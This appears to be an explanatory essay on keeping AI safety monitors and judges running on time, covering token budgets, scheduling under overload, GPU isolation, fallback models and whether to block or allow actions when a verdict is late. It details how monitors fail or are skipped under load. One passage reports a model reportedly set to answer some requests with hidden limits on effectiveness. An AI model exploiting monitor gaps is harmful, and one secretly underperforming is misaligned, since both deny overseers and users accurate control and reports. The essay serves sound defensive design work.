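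A judge that skips reasoning might be the better first choice for some purposes. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning makes safety classifiers more accurate overall but can reduce the share of harmful cases they catch at critical settings. The paper's comparison turns reasoning off by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker, so the same model can judge with or without reasoning.

### A ledger that keeps tokens for the verdict

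The surest way to get a verdict is to stop the reasoning before it reaches the token cap. If a judge has 500 tokens in total and its verdict needs 20, the software can end the reasoning at 480 and make the model answer. The last 20 tokens are then a fully reserved budget, because the reasoning can't use them.

Forcing a verdict guarantees an answer, but the model may not have finished reasoning. This may not matter when the harm is stated plainly. When the model has to infer the harm, a forced verdict resembles an answer given at low effort, and GPT-OSS-20B usually missed the harm at that setting. A judge that can reply only "safe" or "unsafe" then has to guess. Letting it reply "undecided", and treating that reply as unsafe, would keep an interrupted check from being mistaken for a completed one.

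When generator and judge share one allowance, the software has to keep accounts across calls. Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BOSS*, do this for mathematics and science questions. Their system writes several candidate answers and can then spend tokens on comparing them. It charges every token that a model reads or writes to one ledger. Before each call it checks that

tokens used so far + length of the prompt + maximum output ≤ total budget

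Because the check assumes the longest possible output, the total can never exceed the budget. The check is a form of admission control, applied to each call instead of each task. The judge's output is easy to bound because the judge may write only "A" or "B" and has a cap of four tokens.

BOSS is not about safety, and it reserves no tokens for judging answers. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, it ran out on 65.6% of questions before it could start comparing answers, so it returned the most common answer. That default is sensible for a math problem, but the equivalent in a safety system would be to carry out an action because no tokens were left to check it.

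A safety ledger would have to subtract the tokens the judge needs for its verdict before the generator starts. Suppose an agent has a budget of 4,000 tokens and has used 1,200. Its next step has a prompt of 600 tokens and may produce up to 1,024. BOSS's rule allows this, since the total is at most 2,824. But the judge must then read the new step and 500 tokens of rules, and it needs up to 200 tokens to reason and answer. In the worst case that takes 1,724 tokens, and only 1,176 are left.

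Each token the agent writes counts twice, once when the agent writes it and once when the judge reads it. If L is the maximum length of the step, the ledger has to ensure that

1,200 + 600 + L + (500 + L + 200) ≤ 4,000

So L can be at most 750. If the agent uses all 750 tokens, the judge can still read the whole step and give its verdict, and the total comes to exactly 4,000. If the step needs more than 750 tokens, the software has to request a larger budget or stop, because shortening the check would defeat its purpose.

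Reserving tokens lowers scores, and Chang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much. With 4,000 tokens per question, a fixed division between writing and comparing answers scored 59.3% on average, against 60.5% when BOSS adjusted the division as it ran. A flexible system can skip the comparison when the candidate answers already agree. A safety monitor can't skip its verdict when an agent's proposed actions agree, because the agent may propose the same harmful action every time.

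## Keeping monitors running on shared hardware

Reserving tokens for a monitor's verdict does not help if the server generates them too late. This is a literal scheduling problem, because a monitor often competes with the model it checks for processor time, cache space and memory bandwidth. However, most experiments on sharing graphics processors between urgent and less urgent work involve cameras and cars, so their results apply to language model services only by analogy.

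### Deadlines for a verdict

How soon a monitor must finish depends on where the operator places it:

| Arrangement | When the verdict is due | What happens if it is late |
|---|---|---|
| Before output | Before the software shows the response or carries out the action | The user or the agent waits |
| During streaming | Before the next batch of tokens is ready | The text pauses, or the user reads it unchecked |
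| After the fact | Before the harm becomes irreversible | The harm is done |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a streaming monitor at Anthropic that checks the prompt first and then reads the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it. If a model writes 50 tokens per second and the monitor reads them 25 at a time, each check must finish within half a second to keep up. If checks take 0.6 seconds, the monitor falls further behind with every batch. When a 1,000-token response ends after 20 seconds, the monitor has checked only the first 800 tokens, and it gives its last verdict 4.5 seconds later.

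Checks after the fact have much longer deadlines. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system for the company's own research. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full time, the activity continues for an hour, which is soon enough to stop a training run that lasts for weeks but too late to have saved the emails in Yue's inbox.

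### What monitoring costs

Monitors that reason about each case use the most compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal one, Safety Reasoner, which checks whether content complies with a written policy. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute. To reduce this, small classifiers first select content on topics such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. In some cases it also runs after the fact, so that users don't have to wait.

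In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new research monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covered. Monitoring therefore takes 20 of every 120 units of combined compute, or about 17%. That is close to the earlier 16%, but the two figures cover different systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. Two weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company extended similar monitoring to all customer use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost".

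Anthropic's published costs have fallen steeply. The first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, added 23% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs:

| Design | Compute, relative to the previous generation |
|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% |
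| One larger classifier that reads the prompt and response together | 150% |
| A small classifier that passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one | 27.8% |
| A probe that passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier | 3.5% |

Anthropic estimates that the last design adds about 1% to compute, because the probe uses activations that the model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In an earlier experiment on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a classifier that reused the model's computation and added only one layer's worth of its own slightly outperformed a separate classifier whose compute overhead was about 25%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also studies two-stage designs, for Google's models.

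Anthropic's classifiers screen for one family of dangerous content, while OpenAI's research monitors check an agent's reasoning and actions for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. The gap between 1% and 20% therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's monitoring is 20 times as efficient.

These figures all describe computation that monitors used, not computation that operators reserved for them. A monitor that takes 16% of a company's compute in an ordinary month may get none in a busy minute. A reserve has to cover peak demand, which can be far above the average in the design with a probe, because the second-stage classifier uses nearly all of that design's compute. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 5.5% on a month of real traffic. If a news story led many people to ask about a dangerous topic, the probe might pass on half of all traffic, and the second stage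 would need nine times its usual compute, or 18 times if the probe passed on everything.

### When requests exceed capacity

Suppose a server has 100 units of capacity per minute. Each request needs 0.84 units to generate a response and 0.16 to check it, which matches the 16% share. The server can then handle exactly 100 requests per minute. The table shows what happens above that number if generation always goes first, and if the operator reserves 16 units for checks and limits generation to 84:

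| Requests | Generation first: responses | Generation first: checked | With a reserve: responses, all checked | With a reserve: requests that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 110 | 110 | 47 | 100 | 10 |
| 130 | 119 | 0 | 100 | 30 |

At 110 requests, generation takes 92.4 units and leaves 7.6, enough for 47 checks. At 130, generation would need 109 units, more than the server has, so no checks run. A 10% overload therefore removes more than half of the checks, and a 30% overload removes all of them. Most users would still get a response, so they would notice little.

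With the reserve in place, an overload shows up as requests waiting in a queue. That is acceptable for a short peak, but if 130 requests arrive every minute and the server can handle only 100, the queue grows by 30 a minute and holds three minutes' work after ten minutes. The server then has to refuse some requests, a form of admission control that any processor reservation needs.

The operator could also serve and check all 130 requests by shortening the responses. Each request can then use 100/130, or about 0.77 units. The check takes 0.16, which leaves 0.61 for generation, about 73% of the usual amount. Researchers proposed this kind of graceful degradation for mixed-criticality systems, and here it applies to the generator and not to the monitor.

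A fixed reserve becomes too small if checks need more compute. If each check needs 0.20 units, 16 units cover only 80 of the 100 responses, so the server would have to lower its limit to 96 requests and raise the reserve to about 19 units.

### Priorities, memory and interruptions

Serving software can run checks before it generates new text. In the overload example, this works as well as reserving capacity for checks, because each response creates only one check. The server finishes 100 requests and their checks, while 30 requests wait. Giving checks priority also provides them with more compute when they need it, but this slows generation.

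Many operators set latency targets instead, such as a verdict within one second for 95% of checks. A scheduler can use a target to identify checks at risk of running late, but the target adds no capacity, and this one allows one check in 20 to be late.

Even a check that starts at once can finish late, because the server produces tokens for many requests together. *Exstill* (2026) reports the time between tokens for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA B300 processor, with 16,000 tokens of context per user. It was about 1.8 ms plus 0.28 ms for each user. A monitor of that size would need about 0.2 seconds to write a 100-token verdict alone and 0.6 seconds in a group of 16. To guarantee the shorter time, an operator would have to limit how many checks run together.

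Running the monitor on separate hardware would keep generation from interfering with it at all. *Exstill* proposes a chip for small models, including guardrails, that sits beside the processor running the main model. The chip would hold 12 conversations of 16,000 tokens each. A thirteenth conversation would still have to wait to be checked, so the monitor would need its own admission control.

To start an urgent check on a full server, the scheduler may have to interrupt a response. *Queuing for Inference* (Ni and Tripathi, 2026) explains that the server may then have to copy the response's growing key-value cache elsewhere or recompute it later, so resuming takes more work the longer the response has run. By Chatterjee's figures, a session of 100,000 tokens with Qwen3-8B has a cache of 14.7 GB. Over a link that carries 50 GB per second, moving it out takes 0.3 seconds, and moving it back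 takes the same time. A session of 1,000 tokens would take 3 ms each way.

Ni and Tripathi show that a scheduling rule that gives the shortest average wait when interruptions have no overhead can waste a lot of capacity when they do. They propose a rule that interrupts less often but still favours requests that have only just started. They model a system that serves one request at a time and aim for a short average wait, so their rule gives no guarantee for any particular check. For a monitor, the simplest precaution is to reserve cache space as well as processor time, because even a check with the highest priority can't start without memory.

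### A language model that gives way

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data, can also run short. *EDGEPACE* (Mei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied phones and small robotics computers on which a language model shares memory with programs that process camera images. On one such computer, a program handling four cameras missed 72.78% of its deadlines when a background task constantly moved data, but was hardly affected by a task that mostly calculated. Language models move a lot of data, so guaranteed processor time would not have been enough to protect the camera program.

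EdgePace makes the language model give way:

1. It divides the model's work into pieces smaller than a layer, which took 2.26 ms on average in one model.
2. Before each piece, it estimates the risk to the camera program from its memory traffic, the time it spends waiting for memory, and the time left before its deadline.
3. If the risk is high, it holds the next piece back and checks again every millisecond.
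4. If the model's answer is about to become out of date, it lets the model continue even when the risk is high.

Across four devices and two kinds of task, EdgePace reduced missed deadlines by 24.1% to 96.1% and kept 64.9% to 98.5% of the model's speed. On a OnePlus 13 phone, missed camera deadlines fell from 66.78% to 5.83%. On the weakest computer they fell less, from 18.33% to 7.67%. Processing tasks in order of arrival missed only 3.56% of deadlines on that computer, but it slowed the model so much that all its answers came too late to use.

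A robot's safety monitor could take the place of the camera program, but it would still have no guarantee. Mei and colleagues describe their time estimates as the longest they observed, not as worst-case bounds. The fourth step also puts the model's answer ahead of the program that EdgePace is protecting. An operator who considered the monitor more critical than the model's answers would have to remove that step and accept that some answers would expire.

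### Work that a scheduler cannot interrupt

EdgePace can delay the next piece of work, but it can't stop one that is already running. On a graphics processor, a kernel normally runs until it finishes. *TimeWall* (Amert, Tong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this is a problem for safety-critical systems. Aircraft software gives each component its own slices of time, in which no other component may use the processor. A kernel that starts near the end of one slice can run into the next component's slice.

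TimeWall prevents this with a forbidden zone at the end of each slice. If a kernel can take up to 2 ms, no program may start it in the last 2 ms. The remaining time may go to waste unless a shorter piece of work fits.

The researchers then found that their measurements of these times disagreed. Copying an image to the graphics processor took at most 0.077 ms as measured on that processor, but up to 5.2 ms as measured by the program waiting for it. They traced the delays to NVIDIA's library functions, which are closed source, so they could not find the root cause. Forbidden zones long enough for the worst delays would have wasted much of the processor. They enforced budgets instead:

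1. Before each operation, the program asks whether its budget fits into the rest of the slice. If not, it waits for its next slice.
2. A timer runs until the forbidden zone begins. If the program has not managed to start the operation by then, the system suspends it.
3. When the operation ends, the system compares the time it took with the budget. If it took too long, the program abandons that camera frame.

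The system can't kill an operation that overruns without disrupting other tasks in the same program, so it has to wait until the operation ends.

The test ran three copies of a pedestrian-detection program in time slices of 20 ms. With locks alone controlling access to the graphics processor, the worst response time was 42.9 ms. TimeWall reduced it to 19.4 ms, so every completed frame finished within its slice. TimeWall abandoned 1.6% of frames when the detector ran alone and 1.7% when it ran alongside a component designed to disturb it, so the isolation worked. However, TimeWall relies on programs to request permission before each operation, and nothing forces them to.

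Abandoning a frame does little harm in pedestrian detection, because a nearly identical frame arrives 40 ms later. But if a monitor abandons its check of a command to delete a folder, there may be no later opportunity to check that command. At the same 1.6% rate, 160 of every 10,000 actions would go without a verdict.

*curtSCHED* (Zhang and Mueller, 2025) avoids the need for cooperation by intercepting every kernel before it reaches the graphics processor. The system first estimates how long each kernel usually takes. It then divides time into frames of 33.3 ms and runs the urgent work first in each one. A less urgent kernel may start only if its predicted time fits in the rest of the frame. In the paper's example, the urgent work detects objects for a self-driving car, and the other work trains the detector on new images. Without the system, training on the same processor cut the detector's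 speed by more than half.

With curtSCHED, the detector missed at most 0.15% of its deadlines. Zhang and Mueller compare this with TimeWall's 1.6%, but the two systems ran different programs on different hardware, and TimeWall abandoned frames on purpose. They also report an average of 27.6 frames per second against a target of 30, which is a larger shortfall than a 0.15% miss rate would cause. They call the guarantee soft because a prediction can always be too low.

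Some delays came from outside the graphics processor. Before Zhang and Mueller changed how the detector released memory, it missed 1 to 3.2% of its deadlines because the function that released memory occasionally took hundreds of times longer than usual. A monitor with guaranteed graphics processor time can therefore still return late verdicts because of the ordinary code around it.

NVIDIA's A100 processor separates workloads more firmly, because an operator can divide it into partitions, each with its own computing units and memory. In Zhang and Mueller's test, the detector ran at the same speed whether or not another partition was busy. But partitions come in fixed sizes. The A100 has seven compute slices, so a monitor that needs 16% of the processor would get too little from one slice (14%) and far more than it needs from two (29%).

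### A simpler system that takes over

Even with isolated hardware, a monitor can fail to reach a verdict in time. Designers of control systems plan for this by giving control to something simpler. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify with a simpler one that engineers have verified. The complex controller runs only while the simple one could still recover the system, and a separate decision program switches to the simple one before recovery becomes impossible. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the well-understood control rules of the 747.

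Switching in time requires processor time, and *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* (de Niz et al., 2019) added a way to guarantee it. Each task has an untrusted part, which runs under an ordinary operating system, and a small trusted part, the enforcer. The enforcer runs in a verified layer beneath the operating system, so it works even if everything above it fails. If the untrusted part has not finished by a set time, the enforcer starts, with enough time left to act before the deadline.

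By analogy, the same arrangement could protect an agent's actions. Suppose the software must decide within 2,000 ms whether to allow a command, and a simple program needs at most 50 ms to block it, including any wait. A large monitor then has 1,950 ms to reach a verdict. If it doesn't, the simple program blocks the command. The monitor can be slow and its timing hard to predict, because only the 50 ms need a strict guarantee.

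Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has a fallback similar to Simplex's. According to Anthropic's support pages, classifiers check every request, and when they block one, a less capable Opus model may answer instead. At launch, requests for certain work on developing AI models were an exception. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but with hidden limits on its effectiveness. After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 too.

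The parallel with Simplex is limited, mainly because nobody has verified the fallback. Simplex switches to a controller that engineers have shown keeps the system safe. Opus 4.8 is the fallback because it is less capable, so its mistakes should do less damage, but it can still give a harmful answer. The switch is also less reliable, because a classifier has to predict from text whether a request is dangerous, whereas an aircraft's safe region is defined mathematically. Anthropic acknowledged that a later version of the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

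Switching models partway through a long task can also disrupt it. In *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Heloir Yan points out that Opus might carry out step 214 of a software migration after Fable has done the first 213. Yan adds that programs using the model through the API receive a refusal by default and have to handle it.

A fixed refusal is closer to the verified half of Simplex than a second, weaker language model is, because engineers can fully check a program that only returns one sentence or denies one permission. Such a program also needs almost no processor time. The weaker model needs its own capacity, and if it shares a server with the main model, an overload that delays the monitor can also delay the fallback. But refusing is safe only if the system can safely do nothing. An agent that has moved half of a company's files, for example, may have to finish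 or undo the move before it stops.

### Blocking or allowing when a check is late

If the software has no verdict when an action is due, it has to block the action or let it through. Blocking is the better choice when

p × h > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, h is how bad the harm would be, and c is how bad a needless delay would be. If one in 1,000 actions with late checks is harmful, blocking is better when the harm would be more than 1,000 times as bad as the delay. Deleting the only copy of a customer database easily meets that condition, but reading a public web page probably doesn't. A single default for all actions will therefore be wrong for many of them. An agent could go on reading and drafting while a check is late, but wait before it deletes, pays or publishes anything.

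The value of p should come from late checks rather than all traffic, because late checks are probably not a random sample. Leong found that o3 needed more tokens to rate adversarial harmful requests than simple harmless ones, so a monitor may be late most often when an action is dangerous. Suppose 1.6% of checks are late and an agent takes 10,000 actions a day. If the 160 late actions each day were a random sample, they would include a harmful one about every six days, but the actual rate could be higher.

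Blocking everything is also risky, because an overloaded monitor then stops the whole service. Operators who lose customers that way may be tempted to turn the monitor off. A check that needs less computation can reduce the number of actions that have to stop. A probe suits this because it reads activations the model computes anyway, so it hardly competes with generation for time. In Anthropic's system, the final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the separate classifier 0.45. If the classifier were late, the software could use the probe's score alone and block only the actions that looked suspicious. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests on recorded attacks, a probe did almost as well as the larger classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. They did not test the probe as a substitute for a late classifier.

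A person can also make the decision. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). A task running through the API stops, since there may be nobody to ask. These rules apply to actions the monitor has flagged, and *Path to Astra* does not cover what happens when a verdict is late.

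An operator can check whether monitors keep running under heavy load by overloading a test copy of the service. At 130% of capacity, every action should have a verdict from the monitor, wait for one or be blocked. The test should include a burst of suspicious requests, because these make a two-stage monitor use the most computation.
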